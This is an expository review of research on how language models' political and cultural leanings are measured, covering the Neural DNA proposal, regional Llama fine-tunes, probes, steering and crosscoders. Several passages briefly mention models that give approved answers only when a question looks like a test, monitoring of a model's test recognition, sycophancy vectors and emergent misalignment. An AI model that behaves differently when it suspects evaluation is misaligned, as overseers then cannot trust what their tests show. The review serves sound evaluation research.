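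Language models judged nearly all the free-text answers. Bhatia and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore 25,000 answers, and it assigned the same stance as GPT-4o to 93% of them. Graham and colleagues repeated their scoring with three other judges, which agreed closely on which categories had moved and in which direction, but less closely on how far. Whether the model was easier to push left or right depended on the judge. GPT-4o put the average right-leaning shift at 0.14 and the left-leaning one at 0.24, while Claude Sonnet 5 put them at 0.21 and 0.15.

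The experiments also mostly treat ideology as a single scale from the American left to the American right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides mean different things in other countries. Graham and colleagues tested their models outside the American context with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide that compares a user's answers to 38 policy statements with the parties' positions. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens. After left-leaning economics training, it agreed most with the socialist party Die Linke. After right-leaning training, its agreement with the Greens fell from 86% to 75%, but the Greens were still the closest party.

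Hofstede's dimensions don't place values on a left-right scale, but each question that Dierking and colleagues used still offers only two actions. Someone who values both independence and family duty might look for a compromise, but a model taking this test cannot choose one.

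## Neural DNA: a proposal to measure drift and imprinting in hidden states

Most of the training experiments judged a model by the text it wrote. Das (2025), in *Neural Genomics of AI Foundation Models*, argues that this misses changes inside the network, and proposes three measurements of hidden states that he thinks would reveal them. He calls the combination "Neural DNA", or nDNA, because he expects models derived from another model to inherit it, much as organisms inherit genes.

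### Why Das looks inside the network

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. One may have learned a value that also guides its other answers, while the other has only learned which answer its developers approve of and may give it only when a question looks like a test. Das argues that benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases. Tam found an example of this kind of problem in Llama, which gave neutral output even though its hidden states contained a partisan pattern.

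Das explains why he prefers hidden states to weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and to attention patterns (how much the model draws on each earlier word). Swapping two neurons along with all their connections rearranges many weights without changing what the model computes. Very different attention patterns can also lead to similar outputs. Hidden states, by contrast, are the steps by which a model gets from a particular text to its answer. Das treats them as points along a path, one for each layer, and expects cultural effects mainly in the last ten of about thirty layers.

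These are sensible reasons to study hidden states, but whether Das's measurements capture cultural values depends on his formulas.

### Spectral curvature

The first quantity, *spectral curvature*, compares the step into a layer with the step out of it. If h[l] is the hidden state at layer l, then:

curvature at layer l = ‖ h[l+1] − 2h[l] + h[l−1] ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and moves from (1,0) to (2,0) to (2,1). The formula gives (2,1) − (4,0) + (1,0) = (−1,1), whose length is 1.41. Making the path ten times larger leaves the turn at 90 degrees but raises the curvature to 14.1, whereas in ordinary geometry it would divide the curvature by ten.

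The formula can give a nonzero curvature even for a straight path. For the points (0,0), (1,0) and (3,0), it gives 1, because the second step is longer than the first. Das also calls the quantity "latent acceleration", which is a better name.

The effect of size matters in practice because Llama models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer uses it. Suppose someone multiplied the initial word representations, and everything each layer adds to them, by ten. The rescaling would cancel the change, so the model's answers would stay practically the same, but its curvature would be ten times higher. Anyone who can edit the weights could therefore change the curvature without changing what the model writes, although Das describes curvature as "invariant under reparameterization" and nDNA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, on the project's website, says such signals are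 "not easily gamed" by surface-level tuning.

Hidden states also tend to grow in magnitude from layer to layer in models of this kind, so curvature can rise in the upper layers even if their path doesn't turn more sharply. Measuring the angle between successive steps would avoid both problems.

A real change can also leave curvature unaffected. If fine-tuning added the same vector to the hidden state at every layer, the path would keep its shape and curvature, even if the model's answers changed.

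### Thermodynamic length

Das borrows the name of the second quantity from physics, where *thermodynamic length* measures the effort of moving a system from one state to another. He defines it for each layer as a sum over all the texts x in a dataset:

length at layer l = Σ ‖ ∇θ log p[l](x) ‖²

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and p[l](x) for the probability that the model gives the text at layer l. The gradient, ∇θ, measures how strongly small changes in the parameters would affect this probability. Das interprets a high value as a sign that the text is hard to reconcile with what the model learned before.

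The formula sums over the texts, so the result grows with the dataset. If each text contributes 0.5, then 100 texts give a length of 50 and 200 give 100. Das acknowledges this, and dividing by the number of texts would solve it. Das does not specify how to obtain p[l]. A language model produces probabilities only after its last layer, so getting them from layer 20 takes an extra step.

The formula also does not measure length along the path, because its sum of squared gradients measures sensitivity to the parameters instead of movement. Das first introduces thermodynamic length as an integral that adds up the movement between layers, giving more weight to movements that change the output more. If the hidden state stayed the same from one layer to the next, that step would add nothing to the integral, but the sum of squared gradients could still be large.

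### The belief vector

The third quantity is the *belief vector*. Das adds it because the other two do not show in which direction a culture's texts push the model. It is an average over texts x from a culture c:

belief vector at layer l = average of ∇h[l] log p(y|x)

This gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would most increase the probability of the output y. Das calls its length the strength of cultural pressure on the model. Both the direction and the length depend on which output y the researcher chooses, and Das doesn't explain how to choose it.

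The choice of y matters because the gradient averages to zero if the researcher lets the model pick y at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the model answers "yes" with a probability of 80% and "no" otherwise. In a standard model of such a choice, the gradient is 0.2 if y is "yes" and −0.8 if y is "no", so the average is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0. The same happens with any number of possible answers, because the probabilities must add up to one, so any increase in one answer's probability is matched by an equal total decrease in the others.

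The true belief vector would then be zero for every model and culture. A vector measured from a limited number of texts would still have some length, but this would be sampling noise and would shrink as the number of texts grew.

Other choices of y avoid the zero but measure different things:

- If y is the word that actually comes next in the text, the vector reflects the errors in the model's predictions. A model could get a long vector for Kenyan news just because it predicts Kenyan place names badly.
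- If y is the model's most probable answer, the vector reflects uncertainty. In the example, the gradient is 0.2 when the model is 80% sure of "yes" and 0.01 when it is 99% sure.
- If y is a fixed concept, such as "justice", the vector shows how to make that concept more probable. This is closest to Das's description, and he illustrates the vector with arrows for concepts including protest, order and disobedience.

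The nDNA FAQ takes the last approach and uses the probability of a concept given the hidden state. This solves the zero problem, but the FAQ treats a longer vector as a sign that the model is more confident about the concept. Under its formula, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the concept's probability approaches 100%, so a model that is almost certain of a concept would have a very short vector.

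Averaging also makes a short vector hard to interpret. If half of a culture's texts push the hidden state one way and half push it the opposite way, the average is close to zero. A short vector could therefore mean either that the texts have no effect on the model or that their effects cancel out.

### One score from three quantities

Das multiplies the three quantities at each layer, applies a weight ω[l] and adds up the layers:

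nDNA = Σ ω[l] × curvature[l] × length[l] × ‖belief vector[l]‖

Multiplying the measures together solves part of the size problem. If all the hidden states become ten times larger, the curvature becomes ten times higher and the belief vector a tenth as long, so the changes cancel in the product. The multiplication doesn't help when curvature is reported separately, as the project reports it in its main experiment.

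The weights can be equal, set by hand, or tuned to match a benchmark for bias or drift. If one model scores higher in the middle layers and another in the last layers, the choice of weights can determine which model has the higher overall score. If a researcher tunes the weights to match a bias benchmark, agreement with that benchmark is no longer evidence that the score works.

Later in the paper, Das adds the three quantities instead of multiplying them, with a separate weight for each. In his illustrative values for layers 20 to 30 of an unnamed model, layer 29 has the highest product, but layer 27 has the highest sum when the weights are equal. In that sum, curvature contributes less than 4% at every layer because it is so much smaller than the other two quantities.

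The nDNA FAQ defines all three quantities differently from the paper.

| Quantity | Definition in the paper | Definition in the FAQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature | Change in step between neighbouring layers | A property of a graph that links similar words or word pieces within one layer |
| Length | Squared gradients added up over texts, with one value per layer | Distances between successive hidden states, added up into one value per model |
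| Belief vector | Average gradient for an unspecified output, over texts from culture c | Gradient for the probability of a concept c |

A model could have high curvature under one of these definitions and low curvature under the other, because the FAQ's version does not involve a path through the layers. The FAQ also gives two different formulas for curvature, one a ratio of two properties of the graph and the other an average.

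The FAQ adds a fourth quantity, torsion, which measures how much the path twists. Its formula uses the cross product of two vectors, an operation that exists only in three dimensions and, in a variant, seven. Hidden states in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the formula as written can't be applied to them. A researcher could first compress them to three dimensions, but the result would depend on the compression method.

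One measure in the FAQ is better suited to drift. It adds up, across layers, the distance between the model's hidden states for the same text before and after fine-tuning. This would detect the uniform shift that curvature misses, and it provides the before-and-after comparison that measuring drift requires. However, it measures only how far the hidden states moved, and the movement could have nothing to do with values.

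### Regional versions of Llama

The paper, which Das posted in September 2025 and revised in October, outlines eleven chapters but contains only the first. The main cultural experiment appears on the project's website, nDNA. The project fine-tuned separate copies of LLaMA-3 8B on news, parliamentary records, Wikipedia articles and other English-language text from different regions. The copies learned to predict the next word, as in pretraining, but through low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

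It then compared each copy's curvature and length with those of the original model, layer by layer. The table shows the size of each listed corpus and the reported result. The project gives no unit for the sizes, but they are probably in tokens.

| Region | Corpus size | Distance from the original model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 1.1 billion | Small |
| Australia | 420 million | Small |
| North America | Not listed | Small |
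| Latin America | 620 million | Intermediate, varying by layer |
| Middle East | 730 million | Intermediate, varying by layer |
| Africa | 950 million | Large, mainly in the upper layers |
| China | 950 million | Large, mainly in the upper layers |
| Asia without China and Japan | 1.4 billion | Large, mainly in the upper layers |
| Japan | 850 million | Not reported |

The project's explanation is that Llama was trained mostly on Western text, so European or Australian material changes it little, while African or Chinese material reorganises its upper layers. This is plausible and consistent with the surveys in which models' answers are close to those of people in Western countries. Corpus size alone does not explain the grouping, since the European corpus is larger than the African and Chinese ones.

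However, any unfamiliar text might have the same effect. A copy of Llama trained on chemistry papers might also move far from the original, but that would not be a cultural change. The regional corpora also differ in genre. The European one includes parliamentary debates and old books from Project Gutenberg, while the Chinese one consists of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles in English. The project describes the Chinese material as civic and policy articles for international readers, so it may reflect how China presents itself abroad more than what Chinese people value.

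According to the project, all the corpora consist of text originally written in English, to avoid the effects of translation. But the European corpus includes EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, and much of its English is translated from other languages.

### Figures that do not match

The nDNA page lists a corpus for Japan but reports no results for it. The page does report a result for North America, one of the three behind the claim about Western models, but doesn't identify the text that produced it. The project may have dropped one model and added another without updating the table. The page also mentions seven models at first and eight later.

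The size of the effect also varies from one part of the page to another.

| Place on the page | Curvature, Western models | Length, Western models | Curvature, African, Asian and Chinese models | Length, African, Asian and Chinese models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caption of the first chart | Up to 0.045 | Up to 1.0 | At least 0.06 | At least 1.2 |
| Main text | 0.045–0.055 | 0.85–0.95 | Above 0.07 | Above 1.10 |
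| Caption of the combined chart | 0.4–0.6 | 0.5–0.7 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.8 |

Curvature in the last row is about ten times higher than in the other two. A misplaced decimal point could explain that, but not why the Western models' length range in that row is entirely below the range in the main text. The combined chart may use rescaled values, though its caption doesn't mention rescaling. All three versions put the African, Asian and Chinese models above the Western ones, so the mismatch casts more doubt on the size of the gap than on its direction.

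Other figures in the paper also seem inconsistent. The three quantities multiply to between 0.021 and 0.043 for each layer in Das's illustrative table, but elsewhere he gives 0.0024 for an "example layer". That layer may not come from the table, but the product for layer 20 is 0.0245, so 0.0024 could be another misplaced decimal point. Das also describes belief vectors with lengths of 0.15 to 0.50 as large, but every vector in his table is longer than 0.55.

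Some of the references are also unreliable. Two entries list the authors as "A. Author" and "B. Author", which are apparently placeholders. Two others have different authors and titles but the same identifying number, and Das cites one of them as evidence that models learn to simulate alignment without adopting its values. That claim may well be true, but readers will have trouble checking it from his references.

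### Controls and tests of the models' answers

Attributing the results to culture would require showing that an equally large and unfamiliar corpus without a regional slant changes Llama less. It would also require training each regional model more than once, because random factors such as the order of the texts can make two runs on the same corpus produce different networks. The nDNA page reports neither control. It also does not specify which texts the models processed during the measurements, or how many.

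The choice of texts could affect the measurements a lot. Das measures Llama on several kinds of task and finds wider ranges of curvature and length for reasoning problems than for dialogue. He argues that this dependence on the text is a strength, because a model should process different tasks differently. But if the project measured the African model on African text and the European model on European text, some of the difference between them could come from the text. Running the same texts through every model would rule this out.

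The nDNA FAQ responds to several of these objections. It reports that models the project trained with different random seeds varied much less than models of different cultures did. It also reports tests with smaller models, with corpora matched for word frequency and with culturally balanced corpora. These are the right kinds of control, but the FAQ states the results only as inequalities, such as one variance being much smaller than another. It does not give the measured values or the number of seeds, so readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

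The conclusion from the balanced corpora is also doubtful. The FAQ says that the differences between models disappeared when the training data were balanced by culture, domain and topic, and that this rules out an imbalance in the data as the cause. But the differences would also disappear if topic or genre had caused them, because the balancing removed those differences too. A better test would match the corpora by topic and genre and vary only the region.

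The page on the regional models also reports no test of their answers, so it doesn't show whether the Chinese model gives more typically Chinese answers to the World Values Survey than the European model does, or whether either model's answers differ from the original Llama's. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media included both comparison texts and a test of the models' answers, so its results provide some evidence about values. The regional experiment so far shows only that the networks' internal numbers changed.

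*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) concludes that even regional models lack cultural alignment. It tested them with questions from the World Values Survey and GlobalOpinionQA, and with two sets of questions about everyday cultural practices. The same four tests would suit the regional Llama models. If the models with the largest internal changes also moved furthest towards their regions' answers, Das's interpretation would be much stronger.

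The project seems to accept part of this point. nDNA's *The CIVIC*, which introduces its benchmark for cultural calibration, says that without evaluation nobody can tell whether the internal changes reflect "faithful cultural calibration" or damage to the model's reasoning. The paper uses prompts from this benchmark to define the belief vector.

### The cultural conflict loss

Das also names several companion measures. One of them applies to *merging*, in which developers combine the weights of two models into one. nDNA's *Neural Cultural Conflict Loss (nCCL)* proposes a measure of "ideological misalignment" between the two parent models. It first computes an ideal hidden state for the merged model at each layer, as a weighted average of the parents' hidden states A and B:

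ideal = (F_A + F_B)⁻¹ × (F_A × A + F_B × B)

The weights F are Fisher information matrices, which give more influence to a parent whose output is more sensitive to its hidden state. The loss is the distance between the merged model's actual hidden state and this ideal, relative to the parents' average size:

conflict loss = ‖ merged − ideal ‖ / ( ½ (‖A‖ + ‖B‖) + ε )

The small number ε only prevents division by zero. If the parents' hidden states are the single numbers 2 and 4, with weights of 3 and 1, the ideal is (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 2.5. A merged model with a hidden state of 3 has a loss of 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. Dividing by size keeps the loss the same if all the hidden states become ten times larger, which is an improvement on curvature.

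But the loss can be above zero without any conflict between cultures. Averaging two models' weights rarely produces the average of their hidden states, because a network's layers are not linear. Merging a model trained on recipes with one trained on railway timetables would also give a positive loss. The project could test this by merging two models trained on different samples of text from the same region. That loss would show how much "conflict" merging produces without a cultural difference.

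The reported results make this check more important. For almost all of the 28 pairs of regional models, the project describes low conflict in layers 20 and 21, a rise between layers 22 and 28, and a decline in the last two layers. The Europe-Australia pair shows this pattern, and so does the Africa-China pair. If culturally close and distant pairs follow the same pattern, merging itself may be the cause.

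The chart that supposedly summarises these 28 analyses uses a different formula. It shows the distance between two regional models' curvature and length, without a merged model. Europe and Latin America are among the pairs with the highest values. This is surprising because the regional experiment placed Latin America between Europe and China. Europe should therefore generally be closer to Latin America than to China. However, the ranges in the regional experiment cover several layers, and individual layers could differ.

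### Replication and a similarly named method

No independent group appears to have repeated the regional experiment. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a very similar name but is not a replication. It represents each model by a short list of numbers, chosen so that models with similar behaviour get similar lists. It calculates these numbers from the model's outputs for given inputs, without using its hidden states.

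Wu and colleagues use the method to trace which models descend from which, and report finding relationships that nobody had documented. They also built an evolutionary tree of language models that matches the order in which the models appeared. Tracing ancestry is one of the main uses Das proposes for Neural DNA, and he argues that it requires looking beyond outputs. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that outputs can be enough for at least some of this tracing.

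## Whether internal measures add to what outputs show

Wu and colleagues traced the ancestry of models from outputs alone, so a measurement is not more informative just because it comes from inside a network. It also takes more work than a questionnaire and requires access to the model's hidden states. An internal measure could earn its cost by passing one or more of these tests:

- *Prediction*: it predicts behaviour on new prompts better than an output test of equal cost.
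- *Hidden differences*: it finds a difference that outputs conceal.
- *Early warning*: it shows a change during training before the outputs do.
- *Stability*: it varies less than outputs do when the wording of a prompt changes.
- *Control*: altering the measured quantity changes the model's behaviour as expected.

Passing the control test shows that a quantity affects what a model writes, but not that measuring it reveals more than reading the text would. The regional Llama experiment in Das's project reported no answers from the models, so it could not pass any of the five tests.

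Sociologists faced a similar problem with word embeddings, which give every word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In Google's word2vec, the words closest to "she" included "nurse" and "homemaker", as Nelson and Einhorn recount in *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*. A distance between two words is hard to interpret without a check such as a comparison with people's ratings. In 2019, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans made that comparison for the cultural dimensions they found in embeddings.

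Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, trained GPT-2 on Trotskyist writing and measured the distances between the model's internal representations of political words before and after. The distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" grew from 1,523 to 5,345, while the distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385. These changes fit the training text, but Kronlund-Drouault calls the words "cherry-picked" and does not compare the distances with the trained model's answers.

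### Probes for politicians' voting records

A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict a known quantity from a network's internal numbers. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used the DW-NOMINATE score as that quantity. Political scientists trust this score, which places American politicians between −1 (most liberal) and +1 (most conservative) based on their votes.

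The researchers asked three models with about 7 billion parameters for a statement by each of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019 to 2021. They recorded the models' internal numbers just after the words "In 2019, [name] said that", before the statement itself began. They took these numbers from the *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier words. Llama-2 has 1,024 heads, and each one got its own probe:

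predicted score = θ · x

Here x is the head's list of numbers and θ is a list of weights. Training finds the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, λ‖θ‖², which discourages large weights and so makes it harder for the probe to memorise the examples.

The best probe in each model reached a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores of politicians left out of training. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better than linear ones.

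Party membership could explain much of the 0.85 correlation. If the two parties were equal in size and every Republican had a more conservative record than every Democrat, a probe that detected only party would reach 0.75 by ordering the members of each party at random, or 0.87 by giving all members of the same party the same score. The correlation within each party would be a better test of whether the models represent a fine-grained scale.

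Without retraining, the probes also made predictions for 400 news outlets, which had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with left-to-right ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media. So the probes had learned more than a list of politicians' names. But they predicted facts about politicians and outlets rather than the model's own behaviour. Kim and colleagues compared them with other probes and with altered labels. An obvious comparison using outputs would be to ask the model to rate each politician, which would take less work.

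The control test went better. While the models wrote about nine issues such as abortion and gun control, the researchers added the probes' weights, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the most predictive heads. This kind of internal adjustment is called *steering*. GPT-4o rated the slant of the 1,134 texts, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people. Steering strength correlated with slant at 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna.

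In one case, the internal and output measures seem to disagree. The probes' readings across many policy issues suggested that Mistral might lean conservative, but its unsteered statements sounded liberal on average. The two measures used different prompts, so both results could be right. If they do conflict, the study doesn't show which is correct.

Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied the same method to other tasks. Steering also changed how models judged the political bias of other people's statements, but its effects on simulated voting were uneven. The direction the probes find therefore seems to help a model recognise political content as well as produce it. Nourji (2026) extends the probes to the European Parliament to test whether the same attention heads matter outside the United States.

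### Counting political features

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) propose that models differ in "ideological depth", meaning how robust and complex their political representations are. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a model's hidden state down into a few active "features", in this case from a set of 131,000. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

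Kabir and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9B with Llama-3.1-8B. Steering lowered Gemma's probability of giving a liberal answer from nearly 100% to 45%, but Llama's never fell below 80%. As the steering got stronger, Llama mostly refused to answer instead of giving conservative answers. Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features per political statement as Llama. The researchers conclude that Llama refuses because it lacks the concepts to argue for conservative positions.

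The evidence for this is weak. The 7.3 figure includes every feature that was active on a political statement, whatever the feature represents. Gemma had only about twice as many features as Llama that responded more to one side's answers than to the other's. The two autoencoders also came from different projects, and Llama's was trained on the base model, not the chat version used in the study, so differences between the autoencoders may explain some of the gap.

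Comparing two models can't establish a link between features and steerability, because the models differ in many other ways. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the link. According to the abstract, models with more distinct political features are harder to steer, but in the experiments Gemma had more features and was easier to steer. The abstract also mentions removing a core political feature, but the main text gives no results for that experiment.

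### Political neurons

Chen and colleagues had found that training a model on one political topic shifts its answers on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible. A *neuron* here is a single unit in a layer whose activation is one number.

They used Chen and colleagues' data to train a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model on each of six topics. Then they measured how much each neuron differed between the two copies:

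difference = √( sum of (right activation − left activation)² / number of tokens )

About 4.35% of the neurons had a large difference on all six topics and counted as "general political neurons". Another 0.65% were specific to one topic.

The researchers next copied the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original model while it was writing, and its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the activations of neurons specific to one topic mainly moved its answers on that topic.

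They also fine-tuned models on right-leaning answers while keeping the general neurons fixed. The table shows how far this training shifted Llama-3.1-8B on topics outside the training data. A lower number means the shift spread less to those topics.

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons fixed | Random neurons fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
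| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6% for this model, but that figure seems to be in percentage points. The average fell from 0.63 to 0.42, a reduction of about a third. The effect was large for crime and race, and small for science. Fixing random neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons mattered.

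This clearly meets the criterion of control, which is useful because an output test can detect that a leaning has spread but not which neurons a developer would need to fix. However, as in Chen and colleagues' study, the prompts told the models to reflect a political leaning, so the effect on ordinary answers may be smaller.

### Features that differ between developers' models

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different companies without deciding in advance what to look for. A *crosscoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken modified it to reserve some features for each model alone, and trained it on the hidden states of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as both processed the same text.

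One of the features reserved for Qwen corresponded to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. One of Llama's features, for American exceptionalism, turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Over 30 prompts, steering each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

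A refusal doesn't show what else a model might write, so this nearly passes the test of hidden differences. But audits had already found official positions on China in Chinese models' outputs, and the researchers expected such features because of earlier work. The only real surprise they report is a non-ideological feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses requests for copyrighted text.

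Most of the features the method assigned to a single model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it only for initial screening. When they trained the crosscoder three times with different random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature twice. They found a similar Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

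If a feature appears only in Qwen, Llama may still represent the same concept in a different way. The researchers make no claim about where the features came from. A feature in a finished model is therefore not evidence of ideological imprinting until somebody traces it to a source.

### Culture neurons and knowledge that stays inside

Studies of culture have mostly tested what models know. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off neurons linked to culture in six models. The models' scores on cultural questions fell significantly, but their scores on general language tests hardly changed. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one culture's neurons made a model worse at predicting text about that culture, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect.

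*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) instead strengthened cultural features, which led the models to include rarer cultural content in their writing. These studies all pass the control test, but mostly for knowledge, and a model can lose its knowledge of Korean weddings without changing the views it expresses about marriage.

Hidden states can also contain knowledge that a model doesn't express. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of mythological knowledge in 18 open models, concludes that models suppress some of it when they turn their hidden states into words. Research using a method called CultureScope instead found less-documented cultures entangled with dominant ones in the hidden states themselves. According to the mythology study, both could happen in one model. Developers might be able to bring out suppressed knowledge with better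 prompts, but these would do less for knowledge that is entangled with that of a dominant culture.

*CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examined how language models process cultural questions from layer to layer. The models first processed the subject, then identified the relevant culture and finally selected an answer. They identified less-represented cultures later and confused them more often. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would not show the order of these steps.

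### Hidden states and answers on the same questions

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing internal and output measures of culture on the same models. The researchers built 9,261 scenarios from published profiles of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a present. The documented norm is to open it later, but the researchers could add a false statement to the prompt saying that people open gifts immediately.

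When the prompt named only the country, 58% to 75% of free-text answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B followed the documented norm. When the prompt also included a false norm, only 16% to 43% did. A wrong answer in the second case could mean that the model had never learned the norm, or that it had learned the norm but followed the prompt instead.

The researchers trained a probe to predict whether a model would resist the false norm from its hidden state just before the first word of the answer. They scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a case of resistance above a case of compliance, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column covers only cases that the model answered correctly when the prompt named just the country.

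| Model | Probe on hidden states | Probe on the prompt's words | Probe on hidden states, known norms only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.791 | 0.652 | 0.779 |
| Gemma | 0.841 | 0.683 | 0.831 |
| Qwen | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.915 |

The hidden states contained information that a count of the prompt's words did not. They also separated cases that had looked identical in the earlier output test because the model answered all of them correctly. This is the best evidence that an internal measure of culture can predict behaviour on new prompts.

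The probe is still no improvement over an output test that uses the same resources, because anyone who can read the hidden state can also let the model finish its answer and read that. The probe also learned from thousands of answers that other models had already judged, so it depends on output measurement.

Arif and colleagues then blocked the models from using the words of the false norm when answering. The share of correct answers rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma, so the models had often learned the real norm. But leaving the false norm out of the prompt gave almost the same results, 58.8% and 68.0%, so an ordinary output test could have supported the same conclusion.

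The internal experiment did show something the outputs didn't, which is where in the model the false norm takes effect. In Llama, blocking the norm in layers 12 to 15 of 32 produced 73% of the effect of blocking it everywhere, and blocking it in a later group of layers didn't help. The models processed true norms in the same layers, with little sign of comparing them with what the models had already learned. Das expects cultural effects mainly in the last ten layers, well after layers 12 to 15.

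A measurement that takes less compute also had some predictive value. The researchers compared each model's hidden state with and without a country's name in the prompt, which doesn't require the model to generate any answers. Naming the United States changed the hidden state least in all three models, which fits the surveys where models' default answers resemble Americans'. Across the 75 countries, the more a country's name changed the hidden state, the more it improved the answers, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

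The distances between countries in the models' hidden states matched differences in the World Values Survey less well, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 for the 43 countries the survey covers. Running the same calculation on the models' survey answers would show whether hidden states reproduce these differences better than outputs do.

### Early warning and changes of wording

Internal measures can give early warning only if they change before the outputs do. That may leave little time, since the smaller Llama model studied by Bhatia and colleagues had made most of its shift on immigration by about the first checkpoint. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic compared internal features during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model came to recognise tests. This shows that a company can monitor internal features during training, but not that those features change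 before the outputs do, and it didn't concern political or cultural values.

Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's hidden states linked to traits such as sycophancy, are another candidate. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen and got similar behaviour from both models. This is evidence that such vectors can control behaviour, but not that they can forecast it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a model's hidden states before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. The same design would suit a study of political leanings.

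Any such forecast would have to improve on the few-shot prompts that Graham and colleagues used. They conclude that these prompts show the direction of the later shift but not its full size, although the prompts gave the wrong direction in the criminal justice example.

For culture, *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* provides the closest result to an early warning. Fine-tuning on general language tasks reduced models' cultural understanding more when it changed parts of the network with many culture neurons. A developer could use this result to judge in advance which kinds of fine-tuning are risky, but not to predict which way a model's values would move.

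A model's survey answers shift with wording, so an internal measure that shifted less would be useful. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes for political concepts stayed accurate on new data and with different prompt templates, particularly from the middle layers onward. But these probes detect which political concept a text contains. A more stable measure of the model's own leaning would need a probe that detects that leaning and varies less than the model's answers do under the same changes of wording.

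Better output tests can partly solve the problem of evasive answers. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) found that Llama refused up to 30% of survey questions when asked directly, and that 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. They turned survey questions into dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays with elective ones. They describe the result as a measure of "latent" preferences, but it is an output measure, because they calculate it from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word, as Santurkar and colleagues did with survey questions. This method gives a position even when a model would decline to state one, without reading hidden states.

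### Representing a view and holding it

A model has to represent conservative views to write a convincing speech for Rand Paul, and liberal views to write one for Elizabeth Warren. The better it can write both speeches, the more accurately a probe can tell conservative and liberal views apart. Two models with opposite leanings could therefore have equally accurate probes.

Kim and colleagues ran their probe word by word over an essay on immigration in which Mistral gave both sides. The probe gave liberal readings where the essay presented the supporters' arguments and conservative readings where it presented the opponents', so the readings followed the view under discussion. The partisan pattern that Tam found behind Llama's neutral answers could be a political leaning that Llama doesn't express or, as in Mistral's essay, just a representation of what partisans think.

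Nelson and Einhorn also question whether a large language model's representations reflect any one group's associations, since the model combines text from so many groups. Researchers often trained older word embeddings on text from one period or community, so they knew whose associations they were measuring.

A probe may also be detecting topic rather than opinion. If a dataset's liberal texts are mostly about climate and its conservative ones mostly about the border, a probe can score well without detecting any opinion. One check in the ideological-depth study has this weakness. GPT-4o-mini had to guess a statement's topic from descriptions of its active features, so success gives little evidence about stance.

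Researchers usually answer these objections with control tasks. Kim and colleagues' shuffled scores show that their probes cannot learn arbitrary labels, but the probes could still be detecting party or topic, which are real patterns. Arif and colleagues' controls are stronger. Their comparison with the prompt's words addresses much of the topic problem. They also ranked cases only within each country, so the probe could not succeed by recognising which country a question was about.

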